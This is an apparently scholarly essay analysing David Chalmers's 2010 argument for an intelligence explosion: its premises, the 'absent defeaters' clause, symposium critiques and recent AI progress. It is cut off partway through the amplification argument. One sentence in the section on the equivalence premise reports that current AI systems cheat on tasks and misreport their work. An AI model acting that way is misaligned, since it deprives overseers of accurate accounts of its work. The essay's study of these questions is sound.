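# Chalmers's 2010 Argument for an Intelligence Explosion: Its Premises, Its Defeaters and What It Says About Power

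## The argument, its terms and its origin

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design machines more intelligent than themselves, which do the same in turn, until machines are far more intelligent than humans. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in 1965. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's reasoning as a numbered argument. Its conclusion is that superintelligent machines will exist within centuries, unless something stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers usually calls the intelligence explosion the "singularity".

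### Good's argument and the speed explosion

Good had the core of the idea by 1959, writing in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine was good enough, it could design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

The 1965 paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Human intelligence "would be left far behind", and the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Chalmers ends the quotation there, but Good's sentence, as reprinted in the blog post *Good 1964*, adds the condition that the machine be "docile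 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Omitting this condition doesn't weaken the argument that an explosion will happen, because the condition concerns what happens afterwards.

Chalmers spells out a step that Good covers only briefly. If people build a machine more intelligent than any person, it will be better than any person at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same is true of each machine that follows. Strictly, this shows only that each machine could design a better one. To conclude that the machines are actually built, Chalmers adds the assumption that each machine does what it is capable of. Most of the problems with the term "defeaters" come from that assumption.

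A second idea often travels with this one. In a speed explosion, machines get faster and not necessarily cleverer. Chalmers traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) put it into two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Let R be the yearly spending on AI computers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Then:

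- dc/dt = R·x (the community grows as fast as money buys machines);
- d(ln x)/dt = A·c (the bigger the community, the faster computing gets cheaper).

Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years as long as c stays at 1. The equations together give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because growth depends on the square of c, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive R; at R = 0.1 it takes about 11 years. In science, an infinity usually means that the equations no longer apply, and Solomonoff did not believe in this one. He did think hundredfold growth over those 11 years was very likely.

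Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whom Chalmers quotes, gave a version of the argument in 1996 that uses no calculus. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' working time. Once the researchers are machines running on the new hardware, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. The economist Robin Hanson objected at once in a mailing-list reply, *Re: extropians-digest* (1996): "Computer power does not equal smartness." In the post *Re: Singularity* (1998), Yudkowsky described the passage as an illustration of explosive growth, not a technical argument for it.

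Hanson's objection is in effect Chalmers's point that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent. The variables in Solomonoff's equations are numbers of researchers and prices, and the equations do not require any researcher to become more intelligent. A world of human-level machines that ran faster every year would have only a speed explosion. Equally, each generation of machines could be more intelligent than the last and still take twenty years to produce its successor. The two explosions can reinforce each other. If every two years of machine work produced a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, without limit, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four calendar years. Chalmers expects physical limits to prevent that, and his 2010 argument does not depend on it. In that argument, pure gains in speed do not count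 as gains in intelligence, and speed matters only as a reason to think that the later steps will be quick.

### AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers uses three levels:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

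"AI" is thus a much narrower term here than in everyday speech, where it covers any chess program. The gap between the first two levels is also wide. A machine that matched a gifted engineer but not the most capable human alive would be AI but not yet AI+. The top level is deliberately rough. Uziel Awret, in the *Introduction* (2012) to a symposium on the paper, replaces the mouse with ants, which does not change the reasoning.

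All three definitions assume that intelligence is a single thing that people and machines can have more or less of on a common scale. Chalmers grants this at first for simplicity and later restates the argument without it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that a human-centred measure at least captures something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. That seems right, but the importance of the conclusion then depends on the choice of measure.

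Chalmers also stipulates that a system's intelligence depends only on its behaviour, meaning the physical outputs it produces or is disposed to produce. He does this to avoid an objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argued around 1980 that a machine could reproduce everything a brain does and still lack a mind, because it might have no consciousness or understanding. Under Chalmers's definition, a system that does everything an intelligent person does is intelligent for the purposes of the argument, so Searle and Block can accept every premise without changing their position. Chalmers thinks they are wrong and that a system with the brain's internal computational structure would have the inner life too. The argument doesn't depend on this view, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

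Several later critics raised a similar objection, each fearing that AI would leave something out. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield named understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen embodiment and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied in 2012 that the argument does not equate intelligence with information-processing. A critic can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout, and the same reasons still apply for expecting machines to reach human-level understanding and then exceed it. Engineers can supply embodiment with a robot body, and culture with a society of other systems.

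### The argument in two versions

The short version has two premises. There will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. It follows that there will be AI++. Good's reasoning supports the second premise and does nothing for the first, so Chalmers breaks the first into two steps, and adds a time frame and a proviso to every line:

1. Equivalence premise: there will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
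2. Extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. Amplification premise: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Conclusion: there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

A defeater is roughly anything that keeps intelligent systems from using a capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with arguments from brain emulation and evolution. He supports the extension premise by arguing that most methods of making AI are easy to improve, and the amplification premise by claiming that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

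The inference, which chains two conditionals onto a starting claim, is hard to fault. But the conclusion carries the qualifications of all three premises. Its timeframe is the sum of theirs, and a defeater at any one step is enough to block it.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon after"s, which is still within centuries, with perhaps an extra century added. These figures are cautious compared with the forecasts Chalmers lists. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "singularity", expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts from hardware trends, because software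 looked like the bottleneck in 2010. He wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He was bolder about what would follow human-level AI, and thought "within years" a reasonable reading of "soon after".

Chalmers changed his time estimates before publication. In *The Singularity and Simulation*, the philosopher Richard Brown reports that an earlier version of the talk put the step from AI to AI+ at "a matter of years" and suggested only that AI might arrive within 3,000 years. The published version gives a far shorter time for the arrival of AI and a somewhat longer one for the step to AI+.

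Generous time frames make the premises easier to accept, and Chalmers admits to relying on this when he answers the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who thinks the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Hanson complained that such time frames also make the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and culture develops, and given long enough these too would lead to AI++. Chalmers replies that three points a decade for 300 years is 90 points, which might reach the level of AI+ but is nowhere near the gap between a human and a mouse. "Within centuries" is therefore short enough to exclude ordinary progress unless cultural growth speeds up a great deal, and Chalmers notes that Hanson gives no argument that it will.

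Numbered premises are useful even for an argument this speculative because, as Chalmers writes, formalising it shows exactly what opponents must deny. Everyone can then examine what that denial implies. A listener's notes on a 2009 talk, posted as *David Chalmers* (2009), give an example. The listener found the reasoning plausible except for the assumption that anyone could build AI+ at all, since human-level intelligence might be the maximum. This objection rejects only the extension premise, and it commits the listener to the claim that evolution happened to stop at or near that maximum.

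### From a summit talk to a symposium

Chalmers came to the subject as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory in the early 1990s, and came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. At that time people discussed the idea mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, which was independent of the universities. Chalmers thought academics were wrong to ignore it. An invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York gave him the occasion to write about it.

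David Wood's *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009) reports that the talk already included the three levels and Good's passage. In the talk, Chalmers favored simulated evolution as a way to keep raising intelligence, saying it was "where my money is", and called brain emulation "not extendible". Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) also reported that he had rejected emulation as the path to superintelligent AI. By 2012 he gave emulation the primary role in supporting the equivalence premise and evolution a secondary one. He can hold both views because his argument has separate premises for reaching human level and for going beyond it, and copying a brain may be a good way to do the first but a poor way to do the second.

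He gave the talk again at universities from Delhi to Oxford, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the paper in 2010. At a party during that year's consciousness conference in Tucson, Chalmers and Awret agreed that the paper would suit a special issue. The 26 commentaries, some invited and some not, filled two issues in 2012. In his reply, Chalmers sorts them roughly as follows.

| Attitude to a singularity | Number | Commentators |
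|---|---|---|
| Convinced that it is likely | about 4 | Marcus Hutter, Ray Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber (AI researchers); Frank Tipler (physicist) |
| Sympathetic | about 11 | Barry Dainton, Eric Steinhart, and Joseph Corabi with Susan Schneider (philosophers); Ben Goertzel, Murray Shanahan and Roman Yampolskiy (AI researchers); Carl Shulman (Singularity Institute) with Nick Bostrom (philosopher); Susan Blackmore (psychologist); Burton Voorhees (mathematician); Damien Broderick and Pamela McCorduck (writers) |
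| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz (philosophers); Robin Hanson (economist) |
| Wholly sceptical | about 7 | Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott (AI researchers); Selmer Bringsjord (philosopher); Susan Greenfield (neuroscientist); Francis Heylighen (cyberneticist); Chris Nunn (psychiatrist); Arkady Plotnitsky (cultural theorist) |

These add up to 25. The missing commentary is Richard Brown's, which is about consciousness.

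The table is a poor measure of support for the argument, mainly because Chalmers sorted people by how likely they think a singularity is, not by whether they accept his premises. Awret reports that Hanson, who is on the sceptical side of the table, agrees with all three. The contributors were also not a sample of any profession, and only about twelve of the articles deal mainly with whether AI or a singularity will come.

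Chalmers judged the attempt to make sceptics say which part of the argument they reject "partially successful". Of the seven wholehearted sceptics, only Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky engaged with the arguments in detail. This may be slightly unfair to the other four. Awret reads Greenfield as denying two specific steps of the emulation argument, that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it, and thinks that Heylighen seems to deny them too. Prinz instead suggested that humanity will probably destroy itself, or that the creators of a simulated world will destroy it, before superintelligence arrives. Chalmers disputed parts of the simulation story but did not contest the rest, since he had claimed only that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

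## How to read the words "absent defeaters"

Every premise of the argument contains the words "absent defeaters", and so does the conclusion. The argument would be invalid without them, though they are easy to mistake for a disclaimer like "if all goes well".

Chalmers's argument from evolution shows this most clearly because it is so short. Evolution produced human-level intelligence. If evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. The words "absent defeaters" appear where the argument moves from what people can do to what will happen. His arguments from brain emulation and from extendible methods use them at the same step. The step needs some defence, since there are many things that people can do but never will, such as copying out a telephone directory by hand.

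### What counts as a defeater

For Chalmers, a defeater is whatever prevents people or machines from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". Manifesting a capacity means doing what one is able to do. His examples of defeaters are disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

The principle behind this definition is in the paper's tenth footnote. If someone has the capacity to do something, is "sufficiently motivated" to do it and is in "reasonably favourable circumstances", then that person will do it. In short:

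capacity + motivation + favourable circumstances → action

If a system has the capacity to build a better system and never does, either its motivation or its circumstances must have prevented it. Chalmers therefore recognises exactly two kinds of defeater. A motivational defeater is a missing or contrary motivation, and a situational defeater is an unfavourable circumstance such as a disaster.

"Absent defeaters" therefore means more than "if nothing gets in the way". Imagine a machine more intelligent than any person, which could design a better machine. It has the energy, the hardware and the time, and no law forbids the project, but it would rather prove theorems. Nothing is in its way in the ordinary sense, yet its lack of interest in designing a successor is a defeater by Chalmers's definition. The word "prevents" in the definition is a little misleading here, because people don't normally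 say that a lack of interest prevents them from doing something.

The clause therefore includes the assumption that, at every step, someone wants the next system built. People have to want AI, people or AIs have to want AI+, and after that each generation of machines (or whoever controls them) has to want the next. Chalmers allows that getting from AI+ to AI++ might take as many as a hundred generations, so the assumption might have to hold that many times.

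However, not every capable system needs to want to build a successor. One willing builder with the means is enough, provided that nobody stops the work. This isn't explicit in the definition, but the argument needs only one successor at each step, so it seems best to count something as a defeater only if it stops every system that could have taken the step.

The definition is also slightly too loose. It mentions capacities to create intelligent systems, but the argument needs *more* intelligent ones. A company that made millions of copies of the same AI would be manifesting a capacity to create intelligent systems, but this would not produce an explosion. Later in the paper, Chalmers describes the problem as a failure to create systems with higher values of the relevant capacity, which is the reading the argument requires.

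### Is the conclusion trivial?

Chalmers does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because he says that would make his conclusion "near-trivial". The conclusion would then be that there will be a singularity unless something prevents one, and hardly anyone could disagree with that.

We can check whether he succeeds by looking for a possible future with no defeaters and no superintelligence. Suppose that the next four hundred years are peaceful, energy is cheap and every laboratory on Earth is trying hard to build smarter machines. The machines reach the level of the best human scientists, improve a little further and then stall, because each gain in intelligence yields a smaller one in the next generation. Chalmers would be wrong in that future, since superintelligence fails to appear even though everyone is motivated and the circumstances are highly favorable.

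The narrow definition leaves out many things that would prevent a singularity, such as a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level or a process in the brain that no artificial system could reproduce. If one of these turns out to be real, Chalmers can't appeal to the "absent defeaters" clause.

A parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley makes the same point. In the parody, teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion. Adding "absent defeaters" to this conclusion doesn't make it more believable. Even with eager teachers and well-funded schools, a teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching than the colleague's.

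### The same worry about scientific laws

Philosophers of science know this problem from ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") laws, which are generalisations with exceptions, such as "birds can fly" or "an increase in demand raises prices". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) sets out a dilemma that Marc Lange formulated and credited to Carl Hempel. If "birds can fly" allows no exceptions, it is false, since a bird with a broken wing can't fly. If one adds "unless something interferes", it seems to mean only that birds can fly except when they can't.

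A ceteris paribus clause can be comparative, requiring other factors to stay the same, or exclusive, requiring disturbing factors to be absent. Chalmers's clause is exclusive, because a war already under way could stop the work even if other factors stayed the same. An exclusive clause is definite if it specifies everything it excludes, and indefinite if it excludes disturbing factors in general, whatever they turn out to be. Chalmers's clause is indefinite, the kind most exposed to the charge of triviality, because he doesn't list all the disasters and scruples that might stop the work, and he couldn't. This is so even though his 2012 wording, that superintelligence would come unless "certain specific defeating conditions" obtain, sounds definite.

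An open-ended clause can still have a fairly clear meaning. Lange's example in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* is that only aristocrats were commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was a fraud, or he had shown exceptional gallantry as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". Nobody could complete this list, but a reader can tell more or less what belongs on it. A bribe or favour would fit. A general policy of promoting merchants' sons would not, and would show that the generalisation was false. Chalmers's three examples clarify "absent defeaters" in a similar way, and he also gives the general description they fall under, which Lange's example lacks.

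An even more useful idea from this literature is to treat a ceteris paribus law as a kind of promise, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey. Anyone who asserts the law promises that whenever it fails, some factor will explain the failure. That factor must also explain something else, or the promise would be too easy to keep. On this reading, Chalmers promises that if superintelligence hasn't arrived in several centuries, there will be independent evidence of a missing motivation or a bad circumstance. A treaty against the research or a collapse of the electricity supply would be such evidence, but the failure to build superintelligence couldn't itself show that people weren't motivated enough.

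This may be hard to apply to motivation. If machines stay at the level of AI+ for three hundred years, a defender of Chalmers could attribute this to indifference and a critic to inability, and the absence of a successor would fit both explanations. A record of attempts would help to decide between them, since many well-funded failures would favour the critic and three centuries without an attempt would favour the defender.

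### What "capacity" means

The principle in footnote 10 also resembles a well-known theory of ability called the conditional analysis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Abilities* (2010) states it, someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried to. Vetter and Jaster's *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) discusses a more recent version that is closer to Chalmers's wording. In this version, an ability is a disposition to do something when one tries to or is "otherwise properly motivated". The paper argues that it inherits some of the older theory's problems.

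Not all of those problems matter here. In a standard counterexample, a man with a phobia of red sweets would succeed in taking one if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try, so it seems that he can't take one. This shows that a person may satisfy the conditional and still lack the ability. Chalmers needs only the opposite inference, from having the ability to using it, which the example doesn't challenge.

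J. L. Austin's golfer is a more serious problem for footnote 10. A skilled player attempts an easy putt in good conditions and misses by a fluke. The golfer had the ability, the motivation and favourable circumstances but still missed, which footnote 10, read strictly, does not allow. This probably matters little, though, because Chalmers's time frames are decades and centuries. A laboratory that fails by bad luck one year can try again the next, and fifty years of failure would start to look like a lack of ability.

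More importantly, footnote 10 makes much better sense if capacities are general abilities rather than specific ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two tennis players who have the same training. One is standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and the other is miles from a court and has no equipment. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, which requires that everything needed for a serve is in place. If capacities were specific abilities, unfavourable circumstances would usually remove the capacity itself, so there would be few cases where a situational defeater prevented a system from using a capacity it still had.

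In epistemology, a "defeater" is a reason that takes away one's justification for a belief. Chalmers uses the word differently. In the symposium, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, even if this almost never happens elsewhere. The fact that it happened on Earth may therefore be poor evidence that it is easy. An epistemologist could call this a defeater for the evolutionary argument, and Chalmers agrees that it throws the inference into question. But it is not a defeater in his sense, because it does not stop anybody from building AI. A nuclear war could be one, because it could stop people from building AI even though it would not be evidence that building it was impossible.

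### How to classify an objection

Chalmers summarizes his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". The formula is for a general version of the argument that doesn't rely on a single scale of intelligence. In this version, G is a capacity that amplifies itself, because systems with more of it can create systems with even more. His example is programming ability. H is a capacity that people care about and that rises when G does, such as some kind of reasoning.

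Each part of the formula can fail. A structural obstacle means there is no suitable G, perhaps because humans are near the upper limit of intelligence or not intelligent enough to start the process, or because the gains shrink from one generation to the next. A correlation obstacle means G exists but nothing interesting rises with it. The defeaters are the manifestation obstacles, where both capacities exist but nobody uses them to create the more capable systems.

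A reader can sort most objections with the following questions.

1. Suppose that everyone who could build the next system wants to build it and has the peace, money and materials to do so. Does the objection go away? If it does, it describes a defeater. The defeater is motivational if the change in people's wishes was what removed it, and situational if the improved circumstances were.
2. If the objection remains, would any capacity still amplify itself? If not, the obstacle is structural.
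3. If some capacity would, does the objector deny that it brings other important capacities with it? Then this is a correlation obstacle.

Some objections aren't defeaters of any kind. Shulman and Bostrom's point is about evidence, and a fear of what superintelligent machines might do is about consequences. Neither is a reason to think an explosion won't happen, although the fear could become a motivational defeater if enough people acted on it.

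The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, raises a structural objection to the growth assumptions behind what he calls the singularity hypothesis. He doubts that capacities would amplify themselves as fast and for as long as the hypothesis requires, and greater enthusiasm for building intelligent machines would not answer that doubt. If his objection succeeds, it refutes a premise, and Chalmers can't reply that he only claimed there would be superintelligence absent defeaters.

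Someone might also object that machines could write better and better programs without ever getting better at ending wars. This objection, too, holds even if everyone is willing and well supplied. But the objector grants that programming ability might explode, so the obstacle is a possible lack of correlation between programming ability and other abilities. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously and thinks the extent of the correlations is an open question.

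Scarce resources are hard to classify. Suppose the next machine needs ten times as much electricity as the world can generate. We could say that its would-be builders lack the capacity to create it, or that they have the capacity but are in unfavourable circumstances. Chalmers admits in footnote 10 that resource limitations could be classed either way, and he says that this won't matter much for his purposes.

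Whether builders who are short of resources still have the capacity to build the machine doesn't affect whether it gets built, but it does affect whether Chalmers is right. If they have the capacity, the shortage is a situational defeater and his conclusion survives. If they lack it, one of his premises is false. The tennis example suggests that they have it. If capacities are general abilities, the builders are like the player without a racquet, and the shortage is a defeater. Chalmers lists resource limitations under situational defeaters later in the paper, so this seems to be his considered view.

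Not every shortage can count as a defeater, however. If a design needed more energy than any civilisation could ever collect, it would be strange to say that people had the capacity to build it and were merely held back by circumstances. The shortage seems much more like a limit on what is possible. It would be even less fair to count shortages as missing capacities when judging one objection and as defeaters when judging another.

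Awret defines defeaters correctly in the introduction to the symposium, but later mixes up these classes by reporting that Pamela McCorduck thinks "structural defeaters" more likely than motivational ones. Chalmers does not count structural obstacles as defeaters. The distinction matters because someone who expects a structural obstacle has to reject Chalmers's conclusion, while someone who expects a defeater can still accept it.

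### Two misreadings

One online summary of the paper defines "defeaters" too narrowly, as global catastrophes such as a nuclear war or a major asteroid impact. Catastrophes are only part of one of Chalmers's two kinds of defeater. The summary leaves out the other kind, motivational defeaters, which he considers the most likely. Because he counts these too, a peaceful and prosperous world that outlawed the research, or lost interest in it, would not prove him wrong, as it would if only catastrophes counted.

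Hanson comes closer when he paraphrases the clause as the absence of a huge disaster or of a concerted effort to prevent change, but he omits simple disinclination. The forum post *BOOK DRAFT*, part of a planned book on ethics and superintelligence, also lists active prevention of AI development as a potential defeater.

The other misreading comes from the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give an early version of the talk at the City University of New York. Pigliucci objected that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++. He also reported that when someone asked what defeaters were, the answer was more or less anything humans or nature could do to obstruct the development of AI. He argued that without a classification and analysis of defeaters, the whole argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

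The complaint about definitions does not hold for the published paper, whatever Chalmers said that day. He defines all three levels, though AI++ only roughly, and he defines defeaters and divides them into two kinds. Pigliucci's paraphrase also relies on the epistemologist's sense of "defeater", whereas Chalmers uses the word for something that stops an event from happening, not something that proves a claim false.

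Part of Pigliucci's complaint is still justified. He asked for an analysis of defeaters as well as a classification, and the paper's analysis is only a few paragraphs long. Chalmers gives no probability for any defeater, so a reader who wants to know whether superintelligence will arrive has to look elsewhere for much of the answer.

### From the conclusion to a forecast

Some invented numbers show how far apart the conclusion and a forecast can be. Suppose that there is a probability of 0.8 that the necessary capacities exist, meaning that there is no structural or correlation obstacle. Suppose also that, if they do exist, the probability that no defeater strikes is 0.9 on the way to AI, 0.8 on the way from AI to AI+, and 0.7 on the way from AI+ to AI++, each figure assuming that the earlier stages went well. By footnote 10, capable systems without defeaters will go ahead, so the probability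 of reaching superintelligence by this route is:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40

Someone with these numbers should be 80 per cent confident in Chalmers's conclusion but only 40 per cent confident that superintelligence will come. The remaining 60 per cent is made up of a 20 per cent chance that the capacities don't exist and about a 40 per cent chance that they exist but a defeater occurs.

Now suppose this person becomes convinced that very intelligent machines probably won't want successors, and cuts the last figure from 0.7 to 0.35. The forecast falls to about 0.20. Their confidence in Chalmers's conclusion stays at 0.8, because their view of what the machines can do hasn't changed. So someone can consider Chalmers's argument good and still think superintelligence is unlikely.

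Chalmers puts the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at better than even, which is a forecast in this sense. He states this estimate without the words "absent defeaters", so it should already allow for the risk of a defeater at the first stage.

### Is the conclusion too weak?

Hanson's objection that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting is odd, because it grants that the conclusion is true. He is in effect objecting that Chalmers's recursive mechanism adds nothing to what a simple extrapolation would predict.

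Rising IQ scores are only a small part of Hanson's case, which also draws on changes in the rate of growth. The population of human foragers doubled roughly every 100,000 years and that of farmers roughly every 1,000, while the industrial economy has doubled about every 15. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to a few months, and Hanson expects it within a century or so, if it comes at all. So Chalmers is not quite fair in saying that Hanson gives no argument for a speed-up, though the argument is thin, since it extrapolates from two earlier jumps.

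Hanson and Chalmers also differ over what to measure. Hanson thinks a civilisation's total capacity matters more than individual intelligence, because total capacity would cure diseases and end poverty. By that standard, he says, people today already surpass their ancestors of 100,000 years ago on many mental tasks by as much as those ancestors surpassed a mouse. Chalmers answers that this gap took 100,000 years to develop, and he sees little reason to expect another of that size within centuries, even in the intelligence of whole communities.

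Hanson's approach also needs the proviso. He concedes that historical trends need not continue, so his forecast depends on nothing ending them. A world war would presumably be as bad for economic growth as for AI research.

Prinz's prediction of a catastrophe concerns the "absent defeaters" clause, because the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Of the invented numbers, he disputes the 0.9, the second 0.8 and the 0.7, but not the first 0.8. Chalmers is "happy enough with the limited conclusion" that keeps the clause.

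That is a fair reply to someone who claims to have refuted the argument, but it is less satisfying as an answer to Prinz, who was asking what will happen. In the 2010 paper, Chalmers accepts that opponents need to say which obstacle or defeater they have in mind, and that proponents need to argue that there will be none. He thinks it is "far from obvious" that there will be defeaters.

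## How to test the three premises

Once we set the defeaters aside, the argument makes three claims about ability: people can build AI, they can then build AI+, and AI+ systems can build AI++. Progress since 2010 has made the equivalence premise far easier to believe, but the amplification premise still rests on a thesis that nobody has tested directly.

### Equivalence: can people build AI?

Chalmers's argument from emulation has three steps: the human brain is a machine; before long, people will be able to emulate it; and if they emulate it, there will be AI. Calling the brain a machine means only that its parts interact according to laws, as a heart's do. Emulating it means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce its behavior.

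Several well-known arguments against AI do not refute this one, because it doesn't require AI to be a conventional computer program. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus both denied that a computer could reproduce human thought. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Dreyfus allowed that it may work by processes more basic than rules and symbols. In either case the brain is still a mechanism, and engineers could try to build an artificial system that uses the same processes. An opponent would have to show something stronger, such as that a nonphysical mind influences behaviour and cannot be copied. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one.

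The claim about capacity is easier to doubt. Igor Aleksander, one of the AI researchers in the symposium, argued that designing a system more intelligent than a human requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that people could copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory afterwards by experimenting on the copy. He expects simulations to capture individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allows another century for whatever structure remains and one more for the body and its surroundings. His "seat-of-the-pants estimates" total nearly three hundred years.

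The argument from evolution is that evolution has no foresight and still produced human intelligence, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom object that intelligent beings will find such a success in their own past however rare it is. Suppose that intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand if the process is easy, and on one in a billion if it is hard. The inhabitants of a planet where it evolved can't tell from that success alone which figure is right.

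One way to avoid this problem is to adopt the self-indication assumption, which holds that we should favour hypotheses on which there are more observers. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, the easy one becomes a million times more probable than the hard one, because it predicts a million times as many inhabited planets. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this assumption. But this solution relies heavily on a single principle, which would also favour any other theory on which the universe contains enough observers.

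Octopuses provide less exotic evidence. Their intelligence evolved separately from ours, and people would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses were clever, so the selection effect doesn't cancel this evidence. But octopuses are well below the human level, and the last steps to that level may have depended on luck. Chalmers demoted the argument in 2012 because of doubts like these and Plotnitsky's doubts about complexity.

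Both arguments were substitutes for direct evidence, and we now have a good deal of it. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that human-level AI before about 2040 would surprise him. He thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. In 2023, they were limited to tasks that take a few seconds. At the AI company Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. But the systems also cheat on tasks, misreport their work and fail at some research debugging that experienced people can finish.

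Whether this already amounts to AI in Chalmers's sense depends on how we measure general intelligence. Today's systems are far better than the average person at programming, but may be worse at learning continually from experience. But with fourteen years left before 2040, his forecast looks too slow. It would now take a very good argument to show that human-level AI is centuries away. The progress came through machine learning, which he had listed as a possible route alongside emulation, artificial evolution and direct programming. His two arguments were about whether AI is possible, so they aren't weakened if engineers reach it by another route.

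### Extension: from the average person to beyond the best

Chalmers bases the extension premise on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He argues that if there is AI, it will come from an extendible method, or from a method that soon leads to one. People will then be able to extend the method, which will produce AI+.

Chalmers gives biological reproduction as an example of a way to make human-level intelligence that isn't extendible, because improving how people conceive doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limitation. Once a simulation reproduces a brain accurately, further accuracy makes it a more faithful copy of the same mind, but no more intelligent. Emulation can still help indirectly, because researchers could run the copies on faster hardware, have many of them work together, or modify them and study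 the results. But the increase in intelligence has to come from some other method.

Learning systems look more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. But much of today's AI learned from text and demonstrations that people produced. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to demonstrate skills they don't have. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. The philosopher Toby Ord warns that performance may plateau where nobody can check the answers automatically. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he takes this as a reason to doubt that even unlimited computing power would bring ability at every kind of intellectual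 task. So the method is clearly extendible in some fields and less clearly in others.

Chalmers says that, given his definition, the only question is whether AI will come from an extendible method. This seems too quick, because AI need only match an average person, while AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent one, and a method could be easy to improve without being improvable that far. In 2012 he wrote that "small finite extendibility is enough", but it has to cover the distance from the average person to the best, which isn't obviously small. Still, an opponent would have to explain why progress should stop in that range. Perhaps humans are at a local maximum, with no easy path to anything better, or human designers can't build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and a limit within the narrow range of human variation would be a strange coincidence.

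### Amplification: the induction and the thesis behind it

The amplification premise has the most elaborate support. Call the first AI+ system AI1, and call its creator, human or artificial, AI0. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. Each later system AI(n+1) is by definition a system that AI(n) creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI(n). Chalmers then argues as follows:

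1. If there is AI+, there is an AI1.
2. For every n greater than 0, if there is an AI(n), then absent defeaters there will be an AI(n+1).
3. If there is an AI(n) for every n, there will be AI++.
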